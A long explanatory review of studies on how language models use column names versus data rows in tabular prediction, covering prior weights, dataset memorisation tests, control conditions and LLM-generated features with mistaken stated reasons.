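In a real table, the column names and the rows normally agree, so we can't tell from an accurate prediction which one a model followed. Ma and colleagues therefore built 25 artificial tasks from textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles, and arranged the examples so that they didn't determine which input played which role.

One of the tasks concerns a beam that rests on supports at both ends and carries a load in the middle. How far it sags is proportional to

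1 / (width × depth³)

where depth is the vertical side. A plank on its edge sags much less than the same plank lying flat, because the depth counts three times over. Every example in the prompt was a beam of equal width and depth. For a square beam with sides of length s, the formula gives 1/s⁴ whichever side is which, so the examples fit both readings of the two columns perfectly.

The model then had to predict the sag of beams with unequal sides. With a width of 2 and a depth of 4, the formula gives 1/(2 × 64), or 1/128. With a width of 4 and a depth of 2, it gives 1/(4 × 8), or 1/32, four times as much. A model given only the numbers has no way to choose between these two results.

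The prompt had three versions, which differed only in the two lines that described the inputs. The first version called x1 the width and x2 the depth. The second swapped the two descriptions, and the third called the inputs only the "first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension". None of the versions contained the formula. The constant of proportionality changed from one set of examples to the next, so a model could not have recalled the answers from memory.

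To summarise the predictions, the researchers computed a relation score. They asked for each prediction twice, with the two input values in either order, and compared the ratio of the two answers with the ratio that the formula requires:

relation score = log(prediction for u, v ÷ prediction for v, u) / log(formula's value for u, v ÷ formula's value for v, u)

Here the formula's values are always calculated using the original names, with x1 as the width. If those values are 1 mm for one order and 4 mm for the other, a model that predicts 1 and 4 scores +1. A model that predicts 4 and 1 has mistaken the width for the depth and scores −1. Predictions of 2 and 2 score 0. Predictions of 1.5 and 3 score 0.5, because they change in the right direction but by only half as much as they should on a logarithmic scale. The score doesn't depend on the overall size of the predictions, so 10 and 40 would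 also score +1.

For the beam, the median score was +0.95 with the original names, −0.82 with the exchanged names and 0.00 with neutral descriptions. In all 25 tasks, the median was positive with the original names, negative with the exchanged names and practically zero with neutral descriptions. Exchanging the names moved the score in the expected direction in 92% of individual comparisons and reversed its sign in 69%. The effect was weakest for the frequency of a weight on a heavy spring, where the score moved as expected in only 64 of 100 comparisons.

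The predicted sizes were often right as well. About 79% of nearly 30,000 predictions were closer to the value implied by the names in the prompt than to the value they would imply if swapped. Gemini 3 Flash's predictions were typically within 0.7% of the value implied by the names in the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3.2's were typically off by 56%.

The models drew opposite conclusions from the same rows, depending on two lines of text. Relying on the names is right when they are correct, because only knowledge of beams can settle the question. But if an export script had swapped the headings, the prediction could be wrong by a factor of four, and nobody could detect the error from the rows.

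### When the rows contradict the names

In the next experiment, Ma and colleagues took 12 of the tasks and replaced one to five of the five examples with ones that contradicted the column descriptions. These examples had unequal inputs, and their answers followed the formula with the columns' roles swapped, so the column described as the width behaved like a depth.

With neutral descriptions, the median score fell from 0 with no contradicting examples to −0.86 with five. The models had no other information, so they followed the examples. With names, the score started at +0.89 and fell only to −0.24 with five contradicting examples. With neutral descriptions, about 2.4 were enough to lower it to −0.24.

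The researchers turn this difference into a number, the prior weight, which is the share of a prediction that comes from the prior and not from the examples:

prior weight = (score with names − score without names) / (1 − score without names)

The numerator is how much the names raise the score. The denominator is how much the score would rise if the model followed the names completely, which would bring it to +1. With five contradicting examples, this gives (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or 0.33. A weight of 0 means the names had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the model ignored the examples. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the weight was 0.43 for all models together. Individual models ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

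The range across tasks was just as wide. The lowest weight was 0.17, for a formula that combines the bending and twisting of a shaft. The highest was 1.00, for the shear strength of soil, which equals the soil's cohesion plus a fraction of the pressure on it (0.36 in this task). With a cohesion of 100 and a pressure of 200, the formula gives a strength of about 173, while a contradicting example with the same inputs would give 236. The median score was +1.00 with no contradicting examples in the prompt and stayed there with five. The examples were clear enough to bring the score down to −0.97 when the columns had no names. In a longer version with 20 examples, Claude Opus 4.5 still followed the names for this task even when all 20 contradicted them.

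It isn't clear why soil was so resistant. Familiarity with the formula can't fully explain it, because the von Mises stress, another textbook formula, also started at +1.00 but fell to +0.22 after one contradicting example.

Soil strength was the exception, though. Across the 12 tasks in the longer version, the prior weight fell towards 0 as contradicting examples increased to 20. For every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap between the predictions and the relation implied by the names grew from 17–23% to 41–49%.

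### Names as the prior, rows as the evidence

Ma and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. It starts with the odds in favour of a hypothesis (the prior) and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio measures how much better the evidence fits that hypothesis than the alternative. In the beam task, the first hypothesis is that the columns play the roles their names imply, and the second is that they play the opposite roles. The names set the starting odds in favour of the first hypothesis. Square beams don't change these odds because they fit both hypotheses equally, while each beam that contradicts the names lowers them.

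The researchers fitted such a Bayesian observer to each model's scores. The table gives the typical starting probability that the names are right and the factor by which each contradicting example shifts the odds against them.

| Model | Prior weight | Starting probability | Shift in odds per contradicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
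| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, a probability of 0.92 means odds of 11.5 to 1 in favour of the names. Each contradicting example divides the odds by 1.52, so five divide them by about 8.1. That leaves odds of 1.4 to 1, still slightly in favour of the names, and a sixth example turns the odds against them. In the five-example experiment, Gemini's score with five contradicting examples was +0.13, which also slightly favours the names.

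To test the fit, the researchers set the two numbers from prompts with at most five contradicting examples out of 20, then predicted the prior weights for 8, 12, 16 and 20. Predicted and observed weights correlated at between 0.87 and 0.997 for four of the models. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each rests on four points and almost any two steadily falling curves would correlate well. Task by task, the typical error in the predicted scores was between 0.26 and 0.58, on a scale from −1 to +1. The account fails more clearly for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose predictions moved towards the contradicting examples faster with names than without, and for which the correlation was negative. The other four models' results are consistent with Bayesian updating, but many other gradual processes would pass the same tests.

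A model can update in a Bayesian way and still update much too slowly. The contradicting examples contained no measurement error, so someone who knew the beam formula and trusted the numbers would need only one contradicting beam, alongside the square ones, to be certain that the names were swapped. Updating by a factor of 1.5 per example makes sense only for someone who suspects that many of the rows are unreliable. That suspicion may be reasonable for real spreadsheets, but these prompts gave no reason for it.

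### Good predictions from few rows, stubborn errors on unusual data

A strong prior helped whenever the examples did not determine the answer. In the version with 20 uninformative examples, Gemini 3 Flash, which has the highest prior weight, had an error of 17%, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the lowest, had an error of 46%. Similarly, many different relations fit an ordinary table with five rows, and knowledge of the subject rules out most of them. This is why correct names helped so much with five rows and so little with 100.

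A high prior weight is a disadvantage when a table departs from the usual pattern. For example, a hospital might move its oldest patients to a nursing home on their second day, so that, unlike in most hospitals, the oldest patients have the shortest stays. Five rows might be enough to show this to a reader with no expectations. A model with a prior weight of 0.8 would probably still predict long stays for the oldest patients, because it relies on the same expectation that makes its predictions good for other hospitals. Its good record elsewhere would not reveal the problem, because that record comes from tables in which the usual relations hold. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model with a smaller prior weight may be the better choice where new observations are likely to depart from established knowledge.

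Models also have trouble setting aside what they know when they work with plain text. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to accept a false premise, for example that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and then asked whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise matched what they already knew, but their accuracy dropped to about 50%, the level of guessing, when it contradicted their knowledge. Their answers then alternated between the stored fact and the stated one. These were yes-or-no questions about single facts, so we can infer little from them about how many rows it takes to outweigh a column name. The results do make it less likely that the problem is limited to engineering formulas.

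### Models that overreact to new data

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) appears to find the opposite. The study had five models choose laboratory experiments and tracked how their beliefs changed as results came in. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3.5-397B was also tested in the study of names.

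One of the seven datasets concerns a chemical reaction with 1,728 possible combinations of ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration. A ligand is a molecule that attaches to the metal in a catalyst and changes how it works. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed five combinations and then received their yields from a table of real measurements. The prompts came in three versions. The default version gave the real names of the chemicals and described the reaction. The "alias" version replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical properties, and the "blind" version disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars and birds.

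To estimate beliefs, the researchers had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the written reasoning after each round and rate how likely each option seemed to be part of the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the choices, and the two methods largely agreed.

They then applied a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A rational person can't predict the direction in which new evidence will move their own belief, because anyone who expected to be more confident in a ligand tomorrow would already be more confident today. If a model's strong beliefs regularly weaken in the next round and its weak ones strengthen, its earlier updates were too large and it is overreacting. If its strong beliefs regularly grow stronger, it is entrenched in its earlier beliefs. A second test compares how much the model's beliefs moved with how much its uncertainty fell, and too much movement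 relative to that fall also means overreaction.

The models overreacted on both tests, whether they saw real names, aliases or disguised problems. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Errors in reading the beliefs can look like overreaction, because a belief that the judge overestimates in one round will seem to drop in the next. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and confirmed that the corrected tests gave a result close to zero for a simulated rational agent. The correction assumes that the reading errors in successive rounds are unrelated, which may not be exactly true when the same judge reads every trace.

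Yet in the same study, a familiar name led GPT-5.4 to favor a worse option. For the reaction above, the best ligand is CgMe-PPh, but the best known is X-Phos. X-Phos appears 435 times in two large collections of pretraining text, and CgMe-PPh does not appear at all. With the real names in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos in 63.3% of its selections and CgMe-PPh in 5.6%. With the names disguised, it chose X-Phos in 12.3% and CgMe-PPh in 48.5%. Qwen3.5 showed a similar but weaker preference, and the other three models did not. These are names of values within a column, not of the column itself, but they bring in pretraining knowledge in the same way.

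This is compatible with overreaction. GPT-5.4 rarely tried the alternative, CgMe-PPh, and never mentioned it in a fifth of its campaigns. It did not study poor results for X-Phos and then dismiss them. A preference can last a long time when it keeps the model from running the experiments that would correct it. In the tasks built from formulas, by comparison, the researchers showed the model the contradicting examples.

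The effect of another name did fade. One dataset concerns TrpB, a protein that makes the amino acid tryptophan. When the prompt mentioned the protein, the share of tryptophan in the models' first proposals rose from 4.8% to 6.5%, although tryptophan is rare among the best candidates. The difference was no longer detectable over the whole campaign.

On average, real chemical information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, compared with the disguised version, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about two and a half batches. The advantage of names is much less certain here than in the tables with five rows.

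### Do the findings conflict?

The two findings are compatible because they come from different tasks, and the evidence was much stronger in one than in the other. Five results out of 1,728 combinations are weak evidence of which is best, so large changes of belief are premature. A single contradicting beam with no measurement error should be conclusive, so a model that needs six is too slow to change its belief. Akke and colleagues cite research in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and in which language models also overreacted to weak evidence. Both the premature changes and the slow ones would follow if models adjust their beliefs by a moderate amount however strong the evidence is.

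That explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, and their methods differ. The models in the chemistry study reasoned at length and chose their own data over ten rounds, whereas those in the study of names answered at once from examples chosen for them. The studies also measure different things. The prior weight compares a model's predictions with and without names, while the tests of belief compare a model with its own earlier state, so a model could have a high prior weight and still change its beliefs too much from one round to the next. Qwen3.5 was in both studies, but its prior weight was rather low, at 0.29, so its results don't settle the question. A direct test would add varying amounts of error to the contradicting examples and check whether models respond less as the examples become less reliable.

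A third result is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave models 60 problems from five sciences that require a known formula, such as using the temperatures of a cooling object to work out when it will reach a given temperature. They then added ten solved examples generated by the same formula. The examples agreed with what the models knew, so they should have done no harm. In economics, however, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7% with ten examples, and to 76.4% with just one. In geoscience, its accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points, because the model had often recalled the right formula but applied it with the wrong convention, and the examples made up for this.

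Jang and colleagues attribute both outcomes to the same change. In every field, the model derived its answer from the formula less often and fitted a trend to the examples more often. In one economics problem, it correctly calculated how much two competing firms would produce, but then estimated the benefit to consumers by drawing a straight line between the two nearest examples, even though the formula would have given the exact figure.

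Ma and colleagues regard this as consistent with their account, because the prior contributes less as examples accumulate. That explains why the model relies on the formula less, but not why it gets more answers wrong. Under Bayes' rule, examples that fit a formula perfectly cannot make it less credible, so the model should not replace an accurate method with a rough one.

All of this evidence is behavioural. Ma and colleagues describe their own results this way and say that only a study of internal workings could establish whether the models do anything like Bayesian updating. A model might hold something like a probability that the names are right and revise it with each row. Or it might sometimes recall a formula and sometimes imitate the nearest examples, imitating more as examples accumulate. Either process would produce a prior weight that falls as contradicting rows accumulate, but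 only the second would lead a model to abandon a correct formula because it had seen examples that agree with it.

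## Do column names add knowledge, or does the model remember the dataset?

A column name may help a model recall knowledge about the table's subject, such as beams, patients or chemicals. If the dataset is public, the name may also lead the model to recall the dataset itself. Iris, a table of 150 flowers, and other classic datasets have appeared for decades in textbooks, tutorials and code repositories, usually with the answers included, so most models were almost certainly pretrained on them.

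Suppose a user gives a model one row of the Titanic passenger list and asks whether the woman survived. The model answers yes and explains that women in first class boarded the lifeboats early. It may have inferred this from her sex, her class and general knowledge of the disaster. It may have memorized her row, including the outcome, and added a reason that fits. Or it may not have memorized the row but have learned from discussions of the dataset that most of the women in it survived. The answer and explanation would read the same in each case, but a model that does well on the Titanic data from memory may do badly on a hospital's private table, which was never in its training text.

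### Detecting a memorised table

A public table usually circulates as a text file with its rows in a fixed order. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) used this to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the leading models, had memorized 11 tables. In the header test, the model sees the first rows of the file and has to continue them word for word. The row completion test does the same from a random point in the file. In the feature completion test, the model has to fill in a hidden value that is nearly impossible to guess, such as a passenger's name or a measurement with many decimals. In the first token test, the model predicts only the beginning of the next row, and the researchers compare its hit rate with that of always guessing the most common beginning.

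Passing one of these tests is strong evidence that a model has memorized rows of the dataset, because nobody can deduce the next passenger's name from the previous ones. A model that fails may still have memorized rows that these prompts don't elicit, so failure is weak evidence against memorization.

Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular tables. GPT-4 could also complete rows from the middle of four of them, including Titanic and Iris. For the other two, the Adult census table and a table of Californian house prices, the researchers found memorization only of the opening rows, which tutorials often print. They found no memorization by either model of the five tables that were published too late to be in the training data or required registration. The open models they tested could mostly continue only the opening rows, except on Iris.

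These results are old, but the problem persists. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* describes a probe on which eight standard programs score zero by construction. On it, a language model recovered the original answers of Iris and a breast cancer table almost perfectly, along with many of the answers in two other well-known datasets.

A model can also know a dataset without being able to recite it. Given only the name of the Californian housing dataset and its column names, GPT-3.5 generated rows that weren't copies but whose columns were correlated as they are in the real file. A word-for-word test would miss this kind of memory. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that such tests fail to detect contamination in smaller and open models. It also warns that general knowledge can be mistaken for memory when a model is probed. A model that correctly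 fills in a missing age may simply know which ages are common.

### How much memory adds to accuracy

To measure the effect on predictions, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 labeled rows and asked them to classify another. They presented each table in four formats. The original format copied the file and named the dataset. The perturbed format changed a few unimportant digits and disguised names and identifiers. The task format also rounded the numbers, removed the dataset's name, and reworded the column names without changing their meaning, for example from "BMI" to "Body mass index". The statistical format replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on, and rescaled every numeric column to the same average and spread.

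The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The averages are calculated from the paper's rounded results. The last column excludes a synthetic dataset about a fictional spaceship, whose column names have no real-world meaning.

| Format | Titanic | Five memorised tables, average | Four new tables, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 89 | 69 |
| Perturbed | 82 | 85 | 70 |
| Task | 80 | 83 | 70 |
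| Statistical | 65 | 74 | 55 |

Rewording a table hardly changes the problem, so a model that reasons from the columns should do about equally well in the first three formats. GPT-4 did so on the new tables, but it lost 6 points on the memorised ones, and half of that loss came from the Titanic table. Its accuracy there dropped by 14 points when the researchers disguised the passengers' names and other details, probably because it had been recalling the fates of individual passengers. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached only 79% there, so a test on the original file alone would have made GPT-4 look far better than the usual tools.

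The new tables show that memory wasn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 had no detectable memory of them, yet its accuracy fell by about 15 points from the task format to the statistical format. This drop reflects the loss of knowledge about what the columns mean, but that knowledge didn't come only from their names. Rescaling also removed the natural size of the values, and a model can infer more from an age of 71 than from a standardised 1.4.

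### Familiar datasets and generated features

Memory may also help a model build new features, not just predict answers. Han, Park and Lee (2025), in *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration*, measured a model's familiarity with 59 datasets by using the header and row completion tests:

familiarity = 1 − (error on opening rows + error on random rows) / 2

Each error is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's row into the real one, scaled between 0 and 1. If a model's error is 0.1 on the opening text and 0.5 on the random row, its familiarity is 0.7.

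The researchers then asked the model for new features and measured how much these improved a separate predictive program. Gains tended to be larger on more familiar datasets, with a correlation of 0.24. Familiarity accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains, though Han and colleagues call the correlation clear. With 59 datasets, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in 15 if the two quantities were unrelated.

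Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that memory causes the gains. Famous datasets tend to cover subjects that models have learned a lot about, such as income and house prices, so familiarity with the file and knowledge of the subject rise together. The score also gives credit for partial matches, so a table whose rows all look alike can get a high score even if the model has never seen it.

Han and colleagues also tried prompts that steer the model towards kinds of reasoning such as analogy or cause and effect. The extra gain from these prompts was slightly smaller on more familiar datasets, with a correlation of −0.13. They conclude that guidance helps most on the least familiar datasets, but a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in three if familiarity and gain were unrelated.

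### Masked names on newer datasets

Testing a model on data it cannot have seen is a more direct way to rule out memory. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) compared original and masked versions of six fairly new datasets. It tested four models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, all of which now have successors. The models classified rows without seeing any solved examples. In the masked versions, numbers replaced the column names, and "Class 1" and "Class 0" replaced answers such as "yes" and "no".

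Masking lowered accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, by about 20 percentage points on average. The table gives the four models' average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Origin | Original names | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | public since 2018 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| Glioma | public since 2022 | 79.1 | 39.8 |
| Loan | synthetic, 2025 | 65.3 | 45.0 |
| Personality | synthetic, 2025 | 93.1 | 66.5 |
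| Paddy | released July 2025 | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| Students | released July 2025 | 73.6 | 46.1 |

The last two datasets, Students and Paddy, came out after the newest of the four models. Names and labels together added 27 points on Students, a gain that is very unlikely to come from remembered rows, but only 3 on Paddy.

The 20 points overstate the value of column names, because the masking also hid what the class labels meant. On Glioma, a table of brain tumours with two classes, three of the models classified at least 85% of the tumours correctly with the original names but only 33% to 35% with masking, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping the two labels would turn a score of 34% into 66%, so the models had probably found a pattern in the values but, without examples, could not tell which number stood for which grade of tumour. A fairer test would keep the class names or supply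 a few labelled rows.

Qiu and colleagues write that the newer datasets make it less likely that memory alone explains the effect, but that masking can't rule memory out. When a researcher hides the column names of a famous table, the model can't use them to apply what it knows about the subject, and it also loses its best clue to which table it has been given.

### Removing the description, then the names

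In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan (May 2026) removed the sources of prior knowledge step by step. In their system, MARICL, a standard program such as linear regression makes the first predictions. A language model then reads the rows with the largest errors, proposes what the program has missed and writes a short formula to correct the predictions. It revises the formula over as many as ten rounds, based on the remaining errors.

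One table records how much protein a test-tube reaction yields with different amounts of each ingredient. Linear regression predicted too little protein when two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, were both high. The language model suggested that the two reinforce each other and added a term that multiplies them. A formula this short can't store many memorized rows, but the model can still use knowledge of biochemistry to choose which terms to try.

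Removing the description of the subject but keeping the column names lowered performance only slightly. R² fell from 0.513 to 0.478 on a table of enzymes and from 0.590 to 0.561 on one about diabetes progression. On a table of animals, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.2%.

Next, the researchers replaced the column names with labels such as "feat_0". On the protein data, linear regression alone had an R² of 0.412, which MARICL raised to 0.648 with the real names and 0.571 with neutral ones. The share of the improvement that survived is therefore

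(0.571 − 0.412) / (0.648 − 0.412) = 0.159 / 0.236 = 0.67

With the meaning removed from the column names, the diabetes model kept 69% of its improvement over linear regression, though six of its columns were already called s1 to s6, so there was less meaning to remove. The protein model kept 88% of its total R².

In the last step, the system ran without a description or meaningful names, and with a much smaller language model, Llama 3 8B. About half of the improvement remained on each of the three tables tested. Rezaei and Krishnan attribute roughly this half to learning from the data and the rest to prior knowledge, but the weaker model may explain some of the loss. A separate test on the protein data kept the names and started from a better program. In that test, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Llama 3 8B cut the improvement in R² from about 0.15 to 0.04.

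The researchers also invented a dataset with a hidden formula and six inputs that had no real-world meaning, so the model had nothing to remember. MARICL raised R² from 0.370 to 0.914, and its formulas contained both hidden nonlinear terms and never used the irrelevant sixth input. This result comes from only two runs, but it shows that a language model can find a pattern in numbers without knowing what they measure.

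### Why wrong names make a poor baseline

Many studies measure the value of column names by scrambling them, but a model may do worse with scrambled names because they do harm, not because the true ones help. To tell these effects apart, *Beyond Correctness*, a study from September 2026, separates two quantities:

content sensitivity = score with true names − score with altered names

predictive utility = score with true names − score with neutral names

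Content sensitivity measures whether the model's predictions depend on what the names say, and predictive utility measures whether the true names improve them. Adding and subtracting the score with neutral names gives an identity that joins the two:

content sensitivity = predictive utility + (score with neutral names − score with altered names)

The term in brackets is the damage done by the altered names. It has nothing to do with how useful the true ones are.

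The researchers applied this to *TabLLM*, the early system that writes rows out as text. They used its original 11-billion-parameter model on nine datasets and gave it no solved examples. They made the altered names by shuffling the true names among the columns, and used identifiers such as "feature_001" as neutral names. The scores are AUROCs.

| Dataset | Content sensitivity | Predictive utility | Neutral minus altered |
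|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |
| Mean of nine datasets | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |

For Credit-g, a table of loan applicants, the identity is 0.066 = −0.003 + 0.069. The true names beat the shuffled ones only because shuffling hurt performance, and they did no better than names like "feature_001".

On Bank, a table about a bank's marketing calls, the true names raised the AUROC by 0.089 over neutral names, while shuffled names raised it by 0.121. Comparing the true names only with the shuffled ones (0.089 − 0.121 = −0.032) would lead to the opposite error, the conclusion that the true names were useless or worse. Shuffled names still contain the vocabulary of banking, so they may have helped the model identify the table's subject even above the wrong columns. The study doesn't test this explanation.

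Across the nine datasets, true column names helped by 0.088 on average (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.157). This advantage shrank to 0.035 after the researchers trained the model on 32 labelled rows and to 0.007 after 512. Ma and colleagues found the same decline when they added examples to the prompt.

The size of the harm depends on how researchers alter the names or facts. In another experiment, the researchers gave a standard program facts about how health measurements move together, for example that blood pressure rises with age. Content sensitivity was +0.183 when they compared the true facts with reversed ones, and −0.001 when they compared them with random ones. Predictive utility was −0.002 both times because it doesn't depend on the altered facts.

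Rezaei and Krishnan ran all three conditions on their protein data, so the same calculation applies. MARICL's R² was 0.648 with the true names and 0.487 with shuffled names, which gives a content sensitivity of 0.161. Of this, 0.077 is the benefit of the true names and 0.084 is the harm of the wrong ones. In three of five runs with shuffled names, the model gave an explanation that was false for the actual ingredients. It again justified one correction by saying that NAD and spermidine reinforce each other, but the columns with those names held folinic acid and HEPES. That correction still improved on linear regression, so a better prediction did not mean that the chemistry was right.

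### What counts as a neutral name

*Beyond Correctness* sets three conditions for a suitable reference. It must remove the meaning under test, preserve everything else the model sees, and leave the model and training procedure unchanged. Deleting the names often fails the second condition. In the original *TabLLM* study, the values-only version dropped both the names and the layout that paired each name with its value. On Credit-g, the true names scored 0.13 worse than that version, which makes the names look harmful. The difference almost disappeared when the layout stayed the same and only the names changed.

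Even the choice of meaningless identifiers can affect the measured benefit of true names. The researchers assigned the same identifiers to the columns in 24 different ways, so a column might be "feature_001" in one version and "feature_004" in another. The average benefit of true names stayed positive, between 0.088 and 0.124. The estimated benefit varied much more on individual datasets, and on four of the nine it was positive under some assignments and negative under others. The change of sign clearly exceeded the uncertainty from the test rows on only one of these four, Jungle. A single comparison on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much its column names help.

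The researchers then examined 25 published comparisons from nine studies. Eighteen came with an explicit claim that meaningful information, such as column names or descriptions, improved prediction. Only one of the 18 had a control that met all three conditions. Eleven failed at least one condition, and six were described too vaguely to tell. In the one that met all three, from work on TabuLa-8B, a language model built for tables, meaningful headers helped when there were few examples.

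The audit doesn't show that the other 17 claims are false, and the sample is too selective to estimate how common the problem is. Some judgments were also difficult. The two people who coded the comparisons at first agreed on the second condition in only 15 of 25 cases. After they adopted a fixed checklist, their separate verdicts matched on 15 of 18 claims.

### From useful names to domain knowledge

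Comparing results with a suitable reference shows how much column names help, but not why. The average benefit of 0.088 was measured on a set of datasets, almost all of which *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes as at high risk of contamination. The same paper cites research that found effects of contamination on datasets with meaningful column names or categories. A real column name can therefore help a model recall the dataset itself as well as knowledge of the subject, and replacing the name with "feature_001" removes both kinds of help.

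Each design therefore answers a different part of the question.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the file word for word | The model has seen the table | Whether it uses that memory when it predicts |
| Changing details but not meaning | Accuracy depends on recognising the original | How much the column names contribute |
| True names against altered names | Predictions depend on what the names say | Whether the true names help |
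| True names against neutral names | How much the true names help | Whether the help comes from the subject or the dataset |
| True against neutral names on unseen data | Names help without any remembered rows | Whether the model's account of the columns is correct |

*Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) also separates memory from evidence, in this case for data cleaning. It moves the same errors to renamed entities, so the clues in the table remain but remembered facts about the original entities no longer help.

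The best evidence that column names do more than help a model recall the dataset comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that names helped in 93 of 100 combinations of model and dataset. Thirty of the combinations used the six datasets newer than the models. Names must have helped in at least 23 of these, because they failed to help in only seven overall.

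## What goes wrong when models build features from column meanings?

A model can predict a number without showing how it interpreted the columns, but to build a feature it has to write a formula, and most systems also require it to give a reason. The user then sees a sensible reason next to a measured improvement in prediction, and may well take the improvement as evidence that the reason is correct.

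### How CAAFE chooses its features

*Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) describes CAAFE (Context-Aware Automated Feature Engineering), which researchers still use as a point of comparison. CAAFE sends a language model the user's description of the dataset, the column names and data types, the share of missing values in each column, and ten random rows. The model returns a few lines of Python that add one column. Above the code, it names the column and explains, in a line headed "Usefulness", what real-world knowledge the column adds.

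CAAFE then runs the code and trains a predictive program with and without the new column. It compares the two versions on validation rows held out of training, and repeats this for ten random splits of the data. CAAFE keeps the column if accuracy and AUROC rise on average, and otherwise discards it. The loop runs ten times. About 7% of the code blocks failed to run, but the language model received the error message and recovered every time.

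CAAFE, a 2023 method that uses a language model to write code for new features, worked best when the dataset's description stated a rule that decides the answer and that the model could turn into code. With GPT-4, it raised the mean AUROC on 14 small datasets from 0.798 to 0.822. One dataset, about finished games of tic-tac-toe, rose from 0.699 to 0.954 and accounted for 77% of the total gain. Its description mentioned the eight ways to get three in a row. A dataset about a balance scale accounted for another 11%, and its description gave the formula, which multiplies weight by distance on each side. The average gain on the other 12 datasets was only 0.003.

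### Useful features with false reasons

The tic-tac-toe table has a column for each of the board's nine squares, and each square contains 0, 1 or 2. Neither the column names nor the description explains what these values mean. The task is to predict whether x has won. In one round, the model added a column called "number-of-o-wins" and wrote that the number of ways o can win helps to predict whether o has won. Its code counts the lines in which all three squares contain 2, so it treats 2 as o.

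The model took the code 2 to mean o, but it almost certainly means x. In the rows that Hollmann and colleagues print with their prompt, boards with three 2s in a line have the label 1, which marks a win for x. The column called "number-of-o-wins" therefore counts x's completed lines, which is practically the answer to the task. This made the column very useful despite the model's interpretation. The AUROC rose from 0.987 to 1.000, and CAAFE kept the column.

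CAAFE's test could not have caught the mistake, because it uses only the values in the new column and the correct answers. Renaming the column, deleting the comment or replacing it with its opposite would not change the score. The test measures whether a feature is useful without checking whether the stated reason for it is true.

The mistake would matter when someone relied on the description. A programmer who noticed that the code checks for x might change it to count o's lines, to match the name. The new version could no longer distinguish a win for x from a draw.

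Another feature printed in the paper is for predicting which children with sore throats will test positive for group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat. The feature marks children who have both a fever and rhinorrhea (a runny nose). The model's stated reason is that these are two of the most common symptoms of respiratory infections, including strep throat. That is right about fever, but doctors usually take a runny nose as a sign of a virus and therefore as evidence against strep.

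The feature could still improve prediction. Suppose that 100 of 200 children have both symptoms, and that 20 of those 100 have strep, compared with 50 of the other 100. A predictive program will learn that children with both symptoms are less likely to have strep, and its score will rise. If the 20 and the 50 were swapped, the program would learn the opposite, and its score would rise by the same amount. The model's reason for the feature fits only the swapped numbers. Hollmann and colleagues report no score for this feature, so their example shows that the reason was false but not that the feature improved prediction.

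The same fault appeared in Rezaei and Krishnan's experiment with shuffled names, where a correction improved predictions even though its chemistry described the wrong ingredients. It also occurs when a model predicts without building features. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* shows tasks where a model's predictions mostly matched the data but its stated rule described a quite different boundary between the classes.

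A written reason can still help a reader reject a feature. Hollmann and colleagues made up a small dataset in which the only column is a person's first name and the task is to tell doctors from nurses. In the rows they showed GPT-4, the doctors had typically male names. GPT-4 proposed a feature for names ending in "a" and explained that such names may be more common among women and that the professions may have a gender bias. The feature would probably pass the test on data with that bias. The reason is accurate, and a user can see from it why the feature might be unacceptable.

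### Features that pass the test and still do harm

The test is also a weak check of whether a column is useful. CAAFE keeps a column after any average improvement, however small, and Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that they use no statistical test. A column of random numbers will sometimes raise the score by chance, and each run has ten opportunities for this to happen.

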